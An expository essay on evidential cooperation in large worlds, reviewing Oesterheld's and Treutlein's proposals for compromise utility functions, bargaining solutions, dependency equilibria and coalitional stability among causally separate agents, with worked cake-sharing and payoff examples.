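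None of these experiments shows whether people with different values make the same choices, because the players were all trying to do well for themselves. For a more relevant test, experimenters could recruit people who support different charities and have them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for the causes they care about. They could then check whether a player's choice predicts the choices of people who support other causes as well as it predicts those of people who support the same cause. Equally good predictions would give some support to Oesterheld's view, while much better predictions among supporters of the same cause would give some to DiGiovanni's. But all the players would be human, so Buhler could still attribute any similarity in their reasoning to their common origin.

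## What common goal should the cooperators adopt?

Even if agents with different values do tend to choose alike, they still need to know what cooperating involves. In the donation game it meant sending the letter C, but in a large world the agents have different resources and opportunities, and each has to decide how much to give up and for whom. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise a single weighted sum of their utility functions, called the compromise utility function. The hard part is finding weights that every cooperator has reason to accept.

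### Sharing cake without talking

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players who reason very similarly and own six cakes between them. They know one another's tastes and can send each other any amount of cake, but they can't communicate, and each has to send whatever cake she gives away before she receives any. A player's utility is proportional to the amount of cake she ends up with.

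| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Starts with | Could end up with | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 3 to 5 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 3 to 4 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 1 to 2 |

Each player's dominant option is to keep all her own cake, but the redistribution in the table makes all three better off. Player 1 could then swap her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, which would raise her payoff to 6 without making anyone else worse off. The resulting payoffs of 6, 4 and 2 are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player can do better unless another does worse. Infinitely many other divisions, most of which involve slicing cakes, would also leave every player better off than keeping her own cake.

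Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these divisions the players should choose. As with distant agents whose options differ from ours, it isn't clear what would count as the same choice. If player 1 sends player 2 her strawberry cake, the matching choice for player 2, who has only vanilla cakes, could be to send one or all three. Oesterheld therefore suggests that the players first choose a common goal and then derive their parcels from it, since a player can infer more about the others from her choice of goal than from her choice of parcel.

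### Why a weighted sum?

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi narrows down what the common goal can be. It assumes that each cooperator maximises expected utility, and that the compromise is also a utility function whose expected value they maximise. It then adds one condition: if every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. From this it follows that the compromise is equivalent to

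u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the agents' utility functions and none of the weights λ has to be negative. (Harsanyi's proof of 1955 contained an error, but others have since published correct ones.)

Under this condition, if all the agents are indifferent between two gambles, the compromise must assign them equal value, so the value it assigns can depend only on the agents' expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two outcomes gives each agent the average of her two utilities, and its value under the compromise must also be the average of the two outcomes' values. The compromise must therefore be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, apart from an added constant, which changes no decision.

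Suppose instead that the value of each outcome under the compromise were the utility of whoever was worst off. A fair coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben gets 1, and the other gets 0. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both would prefer it to a certain 0.4 each. But one of them gets 0 however the coin lands, so the toss would have a value of 0 under the compromise, and they would have to take the certain 0.4.

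A weighted sum is especially convenient when the agents' utilities are additively separable. Let uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) be what agent j's action, in her own region, adds to agent i's utility. Then

u* = Σⱼ [ Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) ].

Each bracket depends on only one agent's action, so each agent can maximise her own bracket, in her own region, without knowing what the others are doing.

### When the agents have to coordinate

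Some values aren't separable. Suppose an agent wants there to be at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis somewhere in the universe and doesn't care about further proofs. Whether you help her by working on a proof depends on whether someone else has already found one.

Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's puzzles to show what goes wrong. An oil trillionaire called Platonia writes to 20 people who reason alike. If exactly five of them reply, each of the five gets $1 billion; otherwise, nobody gets anything. The recipients can't communicate with each other or share the prize afterwards.

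The natural compromise is to maximise the total winnings, which are $5 billion if exactly five people reply and nothing otherwise. All 20 can agree on this goal and still not know whether to reply. If they all make the same choice, they all lose. The best they can do is to leave it to chance, with each replying with the same probability p. The probability that exactly five reply is then

15,504 × p⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁵,

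where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five people out of 20. This is highest when p is 1/4, and even then it is only about 20%. Each player has about a 5% chance of becoming a billionaire.

The players could do much better if Platonia had printed a different number from 1 to 20 on the back of each letter. Before turning the letter over, each player could resolve to reply only if her number is from 1 to 5. If they all settle on the same five numbers, they are certain to win. The numbers 1 to 5 are a good choice because they stand out more than a set like 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12. An option that people can converge on without communicating because it stands out is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Many Schelling points on Earth are local conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and we can't expect distant civilisations to share them.

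Oesterheld suspects that most people who care about distant regions have mostly separable values. They still can't ignore coordination altogether, because the weighted sum also includes the values of cooperators for whom this isn't true. Leaving those cooperators out would be simpler, but it would also be evidence that others leave you out when your values are inconvenient.

### Should your own values count for more?

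Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the sizes of the weights. An agent could satisfy it by giving her own utility function a weight of 1 and everybody else's a weight of 0. A less selfish agent might give some weight to other values but more to her own. If all the cooperators did this, they would miss out on some of the gains from trade.

An example of Treutlein's shows why. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values gives her 1 unit of utility. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns within each region, so x units spent on them in one region give him √(2x) units of utility. If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

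Suppose they compromise, but each leans towards their own side. Alice counts a unit of Bob's utility as worth 1.5 units of hers, while Bob counts it as worth 2.5. Alice should then spend 1.125 units on Bob's values and Bob should spend 3.125, which gives Alice 10.75 and Bob 4. If both had used a weight of 2, each would have spent 2 units on Bob's values, and Bob would still have got 4 while Alice got 11. Under the biased weights, the last units Bob spent on his own values had little effect, and Alice could have produced the same benefit for him with fewer units.

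Oesterheld was moderately confident that biased weights always have this defect, but he had no proof. Treutlein supplies one for agents with additively separable utilities. If they all use the same positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal. If any two of them use different weights, it isn't, provided that their options vary smoothly. (Where an agent's options have sharp corners, slightly different weights can lead to the same action, and then the difference does no harm.)

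An agent can't escape this by favouring herself and expecting everyone else to be impartial. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who reasons that, if his choice determines what is rational for all the players, he should make the rational policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But the other players don't share his reason for making an exception of Dennis. Like him, they want to do well for themselves, so a player called Dana who reasons as he does will conclude that everyone should cooperate except Dana. Dennis's choice is therefore evidence that the others are making exceptions of themselves, not of him.

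People can make Dennis's mistake without noticing. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor calls this "superrationalizing", meaning that you follow a different rule from the one you think you are following. He imagines a group whose priorities most other cooperators share. Its members decide that a crude approach to the compromise is good enough, since crude cooperators will pick popular projects, which suit them. A second group, whose values are hard to serve, decides that everyone should take extra care never to harm a minority. Each group expects the rest to adopt its rule, but each chose that rule because of its own position, which the others don't share.

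These arguments support impartial weights, assuming that an agent's choice of weights is good evidence about everyone else's. Oesterheld acknowledges that many of his arguments assume perfect correlation. If an agent's choice is stronger evidence about agents who share her values than about agents who don't, she still has a reason to favour her own values, as Finnveden's formula implies. Biased agents do forgo gains, but an agent can't count on getting her share of those gains just by being impartial herself.

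### Ways of setting the weights

The simplest impartial rule is to give every utility function the same weight. Harsanyi defended this by asking what people would choose if they didn't know whose position they would occupy. (Whether cooperators should reason as though they didn't know their own position is a separate question.)

Utility functions have no natural scale. Multiplying all of player 2's utilities by 100 would not change her preferences between cakes or between gambles over cakes, but maximizing an equally weighted sum would then give her every cake. Choosing a scale for each utility function is therefore equivalent to choosing its weight. On the scales in the table, equal weights give all the strawberry to player 2 and all the vanilla to player 1. Players 1 and 2 get 8 each, and player 3, who started with 1, gets nothing.

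Range normalisation scales each agent's utilities so that her worst possible outcome is 0 and her best is 1. Oesterheld objects that this can make a compromise unattractive to some of the people it is meant to include. If a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences get equal weight, the millionaire may have to spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and will get hardly anything back, so she would do better to stay out.

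The same thing can happen between agents with equal resources. Suppose one agent cares above all about a state of affairs that is very rarely within reach, while another divides outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions can move the second agent's utility a long way between 0 and 1 but hardly change the first's, so the compromise will nearly always favour the second. An agent who can see that range normalisation favours her has a reason to adopt it that the losers don't share, and adopting it for that reason would repeat Dennis's mistake.

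Variance normalisation deals better with rare opportunities. It rescales the utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. An agent whose values are seldom at stake then has a lot of influence on the few occasions when they are. Treutlein cites a result by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord that, if we know very little about what the agents want, this method makes each of them equally likely to change the group's decision.

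But equal influence doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits, and Treutlein thinks a rational agent will refuse a compromise that she expects to make her worse off. In his example, player 1 can take an action worth 0 to herself and −3 to player 2, or one worth −1 to herself and 0 to player 2. Player 2 can take an action worth 3 to himself and 0 to player 1, or one worth 2 to himself and −3 to player 1. If both choose the action that is better for themselves, each gets a total of 0. Their utilities vary equally across the four outcomes, so normalising doesn't favour either player. The sum of their utilities is highest if player 1 switches to her other action, but she then gets −1 instead of 0, while player 2 gets 3.

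This example is a weaker objection to variance normalisation than it looks. Player 1 already gets her best possible result without a compromise, so no method could have offered her a gain, and she should never have been included in the deal.

The cake example illustrates Treutlein's point better, because we know that all three players can gain in it. Under any fixed weights, each flavour should go entirely to the player with the highest weighted value for it. Since there are two flavours and three players, at least one player gets no cake unless the weights produce an exact tie. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1, for instance, a strawberry cake adds 1 to the weighted sum whether player 2 or player 3 gets it, and a vanilla cake adds 1 whether player 1 or player 3 gets it. The division of 6, 4 and 2 then has the highest possible sum, but so do many others, including some in which player 2 gets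 nothing.

Oesterheld prefers weights that give every cooperator the same expected gain. This still requires comparing utilities between agents, but mistakes matter less because they only affect who gains more. He leaves several details open, including what baseline to measure gains from, since "no compromise" could mean several things, and how to treat values that many agents hold. If the gains to a value system don't grow with the resources its holders contribute, an agent whose values are already well represented gains nothing for those values by joining.

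### Two solutions from bargaining theory

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly and derive the weights from it if they are needed. He borrows his methods from bargaining theory, which economists developed for parties who can negotiate. Distant agents can't negotiate, but they also have to decide how to divide the gains, and a well-supported answer might serve as a Schelling point.

A bargaining solution starts from a disagreement point, the outcome that the parties would get without a deal. With the cake, a natural choice is that everyone keeps what she has, which is worth 3, 3 and 1. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over this point:

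(u₁ − 3) × (u₂ − 3) × (u₃ − 1).

At the maximum, player 1 gets only vanilla, player 2 gets only strawberry, and player 3 gets the rest. If player 1 gets v vanilla cakes and player 2 gets s strawberry cakes, the product is

(2v − 3) × (4s − 3) × (5 − v − s) = 8 × (v − 1.5) × (s − 0.75) × (5 − v − s).

The three brackets on the right always add up to 2.75, so their product is highest when they are equal, at about 0.92 each. Player 1 then gets about 2.42 vanilla cakes, player 2 gets about 1.67 strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets about 0.33 strawberry and 1.58 vanilla cakes.

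The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also depends on the best result each player could get. It is the Pareto optimal outcome at which every player has covered the same fraction of the distance from her disagreement point to that best result. Getting all six cakes would give a player a utility of 10, 12 or 6, depending on the player, so the distances are 7, 9 and 5. The players can each cover about 26% of the distance, which gives them gains of roughly 1.8, 2.3 and 1.3.

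| Utility of | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's own cake | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Nash solution | 4.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 4.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Everyone is better off in the last three rows, but the equal-gains result still depends on the players' scales. If we doubled all of player 3's numbers without changing her tastes, equal gains would leave her with only 2.1 on the old scale, while both bargaining solutions would give her the same cake as before.

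Treutlein considers the Nash solution more suitable for ECL than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, partly because of how they treat agents who share values. Suppose players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, player 3 has a different one, and the three start with utilities of 2, 2 and 1 and one extra unit to divide between the two utility functions. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared values and half to player 3's, as though players 1 and 2 were one person. The Nash product counts the shared gain once for each of players 1 and 2, so the shared values get two thirds. The players end up with about 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33, as though each had directed a third of the surplus.

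His main reason is that distant agents are more likely to arrive at the Nash solution independently, because it has a simple definition and follows from a short list of plausible conditions. Nobody should end up worse off than without a deal, and it should be impossible to make one player better off without making another worse off. The result also shouldn't depend on how the players are labelled or on the scale used to measure each player's utility. Adding one more condition singles out the Nash solution. For example, if some players renegotiated their part of the deal while the others' payoffs stayed fixed, they should agree on the same result again. Models of haggling also lead to the Nash solution. When two parties take turns making offers, with a small risk each time that the talks collapse, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks to zero.

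Treutlein also reports that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers about the Nash solution as about its rival. He concedes that this may be partly because Nash was more famous and published first. The count is poor evidence about civilisations that never heard of Nash. The solution's simplicity is better evidence, because any mathematically capable species could notice it. But as he says, inferring that other civilisations will find the solution's conditions plausible because we do is a judgement about psychology that no theorem supports. Some of the conditions are also open to dispute. For instance, one requires ignoring the players' labels, which means ignoring how much each player contributed, and many people would consider that relevant to a fair division.

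The cooperators may also agree on an outcome without settling who should do what. Player 1 needs about 1.42 more vanilla cakes to reach her Nash share. Player 2 could send her exactly that amount, or could send more while player 1 passed some of her own vanilla cakes to player 3. If they followed different plans, somebody could end up worse off than with no deal. Treutlein doubts that this will matter much in practice, because it happens only if different agents can trade one value for another at exactly the same constant rate. With diminishing returns, as in Bob's case, each agent usually has only one action that fits the agreed outcome.

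Human cooperators couldn't calculate any of these solutions, because they can't write down even their own utility functions. Oesterheld thinks the rough sense of fairness people use in most negotiations would capture many of the benefits. He also suggests that cooperators ask, before acting, whether those with other values would plausibly have reached the same decision, a check that Dennis would fail.

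## How much is there to gain, and would the compromise hold?

A common goal is worth adopting only if the agents gain enough from it, and it will last only if no group of them would do better by making a smaller deal among themselves. Treutlein's model lets us check both conditions, at least in simple cases.

### Players, types and beliefs

In the model there are n players, each a civilisation in a universe of its own ("universe" here means any region that is causally separate from the others). Each player has a type, which covers her values and her circumstances, including what she can do for other values. She knows her own type but can only guess at anyone else's. A plan, α, assigns an act to every type. If everyone follows the plan, a player of type t has the expected utility

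EUₜ(α) = uₜₜ(αₜ) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) × uₛₜ(αₛ).

Here αₛ is the act that the plan assigns to type s, and uₛₜ(αₛ) is the utility that one player of type s produces for one player of type t by performing it. p(s | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any given other player being of type s. The sum runs over all types, including t. The term uₜₜ(αₜ) is the utility the player produces for her own values in her own universe, and everything after the plus sign is the utility she expects from the other n − 1 players.

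One of Treutlein's examples shows that a player's own contribution matters little when there are many players. Players belong to one of two equally likely types, and their choices are perfectly correlated. Each can either defect, which produces 3 for players of her own type and nothing for the others, or cooperate, which produces 2 for players of both types. With only one other player, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to her. Defecting is worth 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, because the other player's defection benefits her only if they are of the same type. Defecting is therefore better despite the perfect correlation.

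With k other players, cooperating is worth 2 + 2k and defecting is worth 3 + 1.5k, so cooperating is better once k is more than two. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting is worth 18. With a million others, the 1 she gives up in her own universe is negligible next to the 500,000 she gains from the rest.

This reasoning requires many players of each type. If nearly every player had different values, a player could expect only a few others of any given type, however many players there were, and her situation might be more like a game with only a handful of players. Treutlein also assumes that all the players start from the same probabilities for the types, and that they all know this. He thinks dropping this assumption could reduce the gains or make the analysis fail.

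### The double decrease

To see how large the gains might be, suppose there are two types of player and each player has one unit of resources. Spending x units on either type's values produces √x units of utility for that type. A player who moves 1% of her resources to the other type's values then reduces what she produces for her own by only 0.5%, but gives the other type a tenth of what it would get from her entire budget.

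Let p be the probability that each player gives to any other player's being of the other type. If everyone serves her own values, a player can expect 1 − p units of utility from each of the others. If everyone instead spends a share x of her resources on the other type, a player can expect

(1 − p) × √(1 − x) + p × √x.

This is highest when x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is also the Nash bargaining solution, because the two types are in symmetrical positions. Compared with everyone's serving her own values, it multiplies expected utility by

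√(1 + (p / (1 − p))²).

(Treutlein uses p for the probability of meeting one's own type, so his formula looks different, but it gives the same results.)

If p is 1/2, each player spends half her resources on the other type and gains 41%. If p is 1/4, each spends a tenth and gains 5.4%. If p is 0.1, each spends just over 1% and gains 0.6%.

The gain falls so quickly because a lower p reduces it in two ways. A player expects there to be fewer players of the other type, and she expects less help from each of them because they think their help is less likely to reach anyone who is helping them. Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease". When p is small, halving it cuts the gain to roughly a quarter.

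The size of the effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, doubling the resources spent on a value always adds the same amount of utility, whether from one unit to two or from a million to two million. A player with a billion units who gives half of them to the other type reduces what she produces for her own values from about 20.7 to 20.0, and raises what she produces for the other type from nothing to 20.0. In this case the best compromise is for each player to spend a share p of her resources on the other type. The gains are:

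| Probability of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

As resources grow without limit, the gain approaches p / (1 − p), so for small p it is roughly proportional to p rather than p².

Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia". In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler asked what would happen if humanity had a thousand times as many resources, and argued that cooperating would then be a safer way to end up better off than fighting over them. In *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024), he wrote that such prospects can weaken the incentives for greed and conflict even when one party's share can grow only at another's expense. With logarithmic returns, reaching a deal at all matters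 much more than getting a larger share of it.

The percentages for logarithmic returns depend on where zero utility is set. Treutlein sets it at the point where a value receives one unit of resources, and a different choice would change every figure in the last two columns. The difference in how fast the gains shrink is more informative than the difference between 41% and 93%.

It is also unclear whether either curve fits the values that matter most to ECL. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible may get almost twice as much value from twice the resources. If returns were exactly proportional for both types, moving resources from one type to the other would take as much value from the first as it gave the second, so the players would gain nothing unless some of them were better placed to serve the other type's values than their own.

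### Rare values and weak correlations

The double decrease arises when each type believes that the other is rare, so it doesn't mean that agents with rare values have little to gain. Treutlein also considers a case where everyone agrees that three quarters of the players are of type 1 and a quarter are of type 2. Returns are again square roots, and he weights each type's gains by how common it is. In the resulting compromise, players of both types spend about 85% of their resources on type 1's values and 15% on type 2's.

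Type 1's expected utility rises from 0.75 to about 0.92, and type 2's rises from 0.25 to about 0.39. The majority therefore gains about 23%, although its members give the other type a probability of only 1/4. When both types gave each other that probability, they gained 5.4%. The majority gains more here because the minority knows it is a minority, and so expects its help to benefit many players who are helping it.

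We can use the same formulas to estimate the gain if, as DiGiovanni worries, we correlate mainly with agents who share our values, because p can also reflect doubts about whether agents of the other type reason as we do. Suppose the two types are equally common, but each player's correlation with the other type is a hundredth of her correlation with her own. The ratio p / (1 − p) is then effectively 1/100. The gain is about 0.005% with square-root returns, and about 0.7% with logarithmic returns and a billion units.

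The gain stays above zero even if the correlation between types is weak, because players can choose how much to give and the first bit of help hardly sets back their own goals. But a sceptic only needs to show that the correlation is weak enough for the best compromise to be almost the same as acting on one's own values.

### Can cooperation be an equilibrium?

Game theorists usually test an arrangement by asking whether it is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own act. If players are unsure of one another's types, the equivalent is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. When utilities are additively separable, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to serve her own values, apart from ties between equally good acts. This is expected, because the test holds the other players' acts fixed and the case for ECL depends on not doing so.

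Treutlein therefore uses a different test, Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium. A dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to every combination of the players' acts. Each act that a player has some chance of performing must have the highest expected utility for her, conditional on her performing it.

In the prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose there is a 99% chance that both cooperate and a 1% chance that both defect. A player then expects $3 conditional on cooperating and $1 conditional on defecting. These beliefs are not yet an equilibrium, because they leave a 1% chance of defecting, which is the worse option. But the conditional payoffs stay the same as that chance shrinks towards zero, and in the limit both players are certain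 to cooperate. That limit is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn defines the equilibrium through a limit because probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined if defecting has zero probability.

Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since defecting is the best choice if the players regard their acts as independent. Other equilibria lie in between. Suppose the probability that both players cooperate is 2/7, the probability that both defect is 3/7, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/7. A player who cooperates then has a 2/3 chance of meeting a cooperator and an expected payoff of $2. A player who defects has a 1/4 chance of meeting a cooperator and an expected payoff of 5/4 + 3/4, which is also $2. Since neither option is better, these beliefs also form a dependency equilibrium.

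Treutlein proves that any plan that gives every type at least as much expected utility as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn had proved this for two players who know each other's payoffs. Treutlein's proof constructs beliefs under which a player expects everyone else to do their part if she does hers, and to serve their own values if she does anything else. Departing from the plan then gets her no more than she would have had without any cooperation.

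The result shows that cooperation between distant agents can be coherent, since there are consistent beliefs under which it is each player's best choice. But it doesn't show that anyone ought to hold those beliefs. They are quite peculiar, because a player who gave slightly less than her share would have to expect the others to abandon the compromise entirely. In a repeated game, players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who departs from them. Here nobody punishes anyone, so only some similarity in how the players reason could link a small departure to a general collapse.

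The result also doesn't help the players choose between compromises. In the cake example, it covers equal gains, the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a division that gives almost the whole gain to one player, and even the outcome where all players keep their own cakes.

A player may also find it hard to predict what others will do if she cooperates, because she has to work out how they reason while they are trying to work out how she does. Treutlein argues that she can't settle her beliefs first and then choose an act, because how she is prepared to respond to the others may affect what she should expect from them. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, said this was quite connected to some of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

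### What happens without a deal?

Any estimate of the gains from compromise depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties don't reach a compromise. The obvious choice is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which everyone pursues her own values. But in ordinary bargaining, a party can sometimes get a better deal by threatening to do something worse than what she would do in that equilibrium.

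Treutlein gives an example with two players, here called Rosa and Tim. Rosa chooses a row, Tim chooses a column, and Rosa's payoff is listed first.

| | Tim's option A | Tim's option B | Tim's option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's option 1 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 5 | −4 and 2 |
| Rosa's option 2 | 5 and 2 | 3 and 3 | −3 and 2 |

If both serve their own interests, they end up with 3 each. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 4 each. But suppose Tim says he will choose C if they don't reach a deal. He would lose only 1 by doing this, while Rosa would lose 6. The disagreement point is then −3 for Rosa and 2 for Tim, and the bargaining solution gives Rosa 2.5 and Tim 4.75. The threat leaves Rosa with less than the 3 she would have had if they had never bargained.

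An outcome like this, where neither player could improve their own final share by choosing a different fallback, is called the threat point, which John Nash proposed in 1953. Treutlein shows that a compromise measured from the threat point is also a dependency equilibrium, so requiring a dependency equilibrium doesn't rule out that compromise.

Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL. Nobody can deliver a threat to a distant agent, and people often can't commit themselves to carrying one out. It also seems reasonable for a rational agent to refuse to reward coercion. But nobody can make an offer to a distant agent either, and he still uses bargaining theory to predict which compromise such agents would reach. If imagined offers are relevant to that question, we need a further argument to show that imagined threats are not.

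### Would some agents do better on their own?

In a bargaining problem, either everyone agrees or there is no deal. Distant agents have more options, since some of them could compromise among themselves and ignore the rest. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving. The set of stable outcomes is called the core.

The Nash bargaining solution can fall outside the set of stable outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben can each produce 3 for themselves alone, 2.5 for each of the two of them, or 2 for each of Ann, Ben and a third player, Cleo. Cleo can produce either 3 for herself or 0.5 each for Ann and Ben. If they all serve their own values, each gets 3. The Nash solution gives Ann and Ben 4.33 each and Cleo 5.67, so Cleo gains twice as much as either of them while doing nothing for them. Ann and Ben could get 5 each by cooperating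 only with each other. That outcome is stable, and Cleo gets the 3 she would have had anyway.

Another of Treutlein's examples may have no stable outcome. Cleo now benefits when Ann and Ben pursue their separate aims, but gets nothing from them when they pursue an aim that only those two share.

| What Ann and Ben both do | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve their own separate aims | 5 | 5 | 15 |
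| Serve the aim they share | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Compromise with Cleo | 6 | 6 | 17 |

All three players prefer the compromise to pursuing their separate aims. But Ann and Ben can get 8 each without Cleo, so they won't accept less. If Cleo assumes that without a deal they would return to their separate aims, she won't accept less than 15, and no outcome satisfies all three.

Cleo's assumption causes the problem, because Ann and Ben have no reason to return to their separate aims when they can do better together. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Bayesian Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point.

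More encouragingly, he uses a theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967 to prove that, when utilities are additively separable, at least one outcome is stable if players who consider leaving are pessimistic enough about how the others would respond. They need only expect the least favourable response that the others could make as part of an efficient deal among themselves, not threats. In the table, Cleo would then expect only 5 without a deal, and the outcome of 8, 8 and 5 would be stable.

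Treutlein suggests using the same pessimistic expectation as the disagreement point, and writes that the bargaining solution would then be stable. But it is still unstable in his own example with payoffs of 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The worst efficient response there is for the other players to do nothing for you, so the disagreement point is still 3 for each player and the Nash solution doesn't change. Ann and Ben would still do better without Cleo. Using an already stable outcome as the disagreement point would solve the problem, because every player would get at least as much as in that outcome. But the players would first have to agree on which stable outcome to use.

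Distant agents can't announce that they are leaving a compromise, or see that others have left. Instead, Ann would conclude that she and agents like Ben do better on their own, and her reaching this conclusion would be evidence that Ben reaches it too. With many value systems, many groups are possible, and each agent has to guess which one the others will settle on. Those who guess wrong will spend resources on values whose holders do nothing for them in return. Treutlein leaves open how much of the gains from trade would be lost if agents settled on different compromises.

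## Whose values count, and can we know them?

Ann and Ben had a reason to leave Cleo out of their compromise, because she could do so little for them. But Oesterheld argues that in ECL it would be a mistake for an agent to help only those who can help her in return, because the agents who benefit from her cooperation don't have to be the ones who benefit her.

### Helping those who can't help you

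He illustrates this with a game called the donation ladder. Many players who think alike are on a list, and none knows her position. Each can either give $5 to the next player on the list or take $2 for herself. Nobody further down the list can do anything for the giver. Playing the game repeatedly wouldn't change this, because players can't reward or punish anyone above them.

Any money you receive will come from the player above you, and your choice is evidence about hers. If the two of you always choose alike, giving gets you $5 and taking gets you $2. With a weaker correlation, you also have to consider the chance that you are at the top. On a list of 100 players that chance is 1%, so giving is better if 0.99 × 5 × Δ > 2, which means Δ must be above about 0.4. (If the players knew their positions, the one at the top would have no reason to give, and her defection could spread down the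 list.)

Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to power. Suppose you lead a civilisation in a universe where most civilisations hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest. You find one that has very weak defences and still suffers from diseases you could cure instantly. It can neither reward you for sparing it nor punish you for attacking, and your advisers want to destroy it and take its resources. But if you attack, you should expect stronger civilisations that reason as you do to attack the weaker ones they find, and yours may be among them. The more confident you are that nobody is stronger, the less this matters. Civilisations therefore have a reason to conceal their strength. If they all displayed it, the strongest would know its position and lose this reason to spare the others.

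Some agents in ECL may be unable to help others. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that computation can't produce it. Luca thinks there are other universes that run entirely on computation. Their inhabitants reason about whether to cooperate much as he does, but nothing they do at home has any value to him. They may care about what happens in his universe, though, and he can do things they would like while giving up very little. He has reason to, because doing so is evidence that other agents, including some he can't help, are promoting what he values.

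The same applies to agents who have never considered that the world might be large. They may cooperate with similar agents in their own region without thinking of us, and we would still have a reason to help them.

### Whom to leave out

Oesterheld accepts one restriction, which is to exclude agents who don't cooperate on the basis of correlated decisions at all. A cooperator can adopt this rule safely because it will never exclude her, however many others adopt it too. (Beings that can't reason in this way, such as animals, then count only if some cooperator cares about them.)

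Any narrower rule risks repeating Dennis's mistake of making an exception of himself. If you help only agents who can help you, that is evidence that stronger agents also help only those who can help them, which may exclude you.

This argument is weaker for agents who know how much they have to offer compared with other cooperators. Ann and Ben know that they can produce more for others than Cleo can, and nobody in their example can exclude them, so they lose nothing by leaving her out. The argument is stronger for humans, who don't know how they compare.

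### Five conditions

Some agents reason in the right way but have values that allow no compromise. Oesterheld lists five conditions an agent must meet to gain from ECL.

To gain from cooperating with distant agents, a person must care about the state of the world, not only about her own actions or state of mind. Someone whose sole aim is never to tell a lie has nothing to gain from what distant agents do. Such people are probably rare. Oesterheld cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which only 24% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, but 68% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed fewer people. Many people who refuse to lie also want there to be less lying in general, which is a preference about the world that others can help satisfy.

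A cooperator must also care about places where other cooperators live, not just her own planet. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) introduces the term "universe-wide values" for a more demanding version of this condition. People with such values would care more about a large enough effect beyond their causal reach than about anything they did nearby. Finnveden thinks these values are probably only part of what most people care about. If so, ECL could guide how people act on those values, but not how much weight to give them.

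The third condition is that other cooperators can work out what she values. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one small part could ruin a future built on them. Without our dislike of boredom, for example, that future might consist of a single excellent experience repeated forever. A species would fail the condition if its values depended on many such details and nobody elsewhere could guess them. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates, since repeated happiness would still be much better than a world full of suffering.

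He adds that errors matter less if the values of evolved agents lie close together. An attempt to help one group that slightly misjudges its values will then help another group with similar values. If values instead form small, widely separated clusters, an attempt with even a slight error may help nobody.

Fourth, somebody else must have the power to help her. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who think a great deal about decision theory but care only about Namuhs. Their bodies can't exist under our laws of physics, and they don't value simulations of themselves, so we can't do anything for them. He also imagines a civilisation of superb mathematicians who want only to discover interesting new theorems. We could spend resources on finding theorems for them, but they would probably prove the same theorems without our help.

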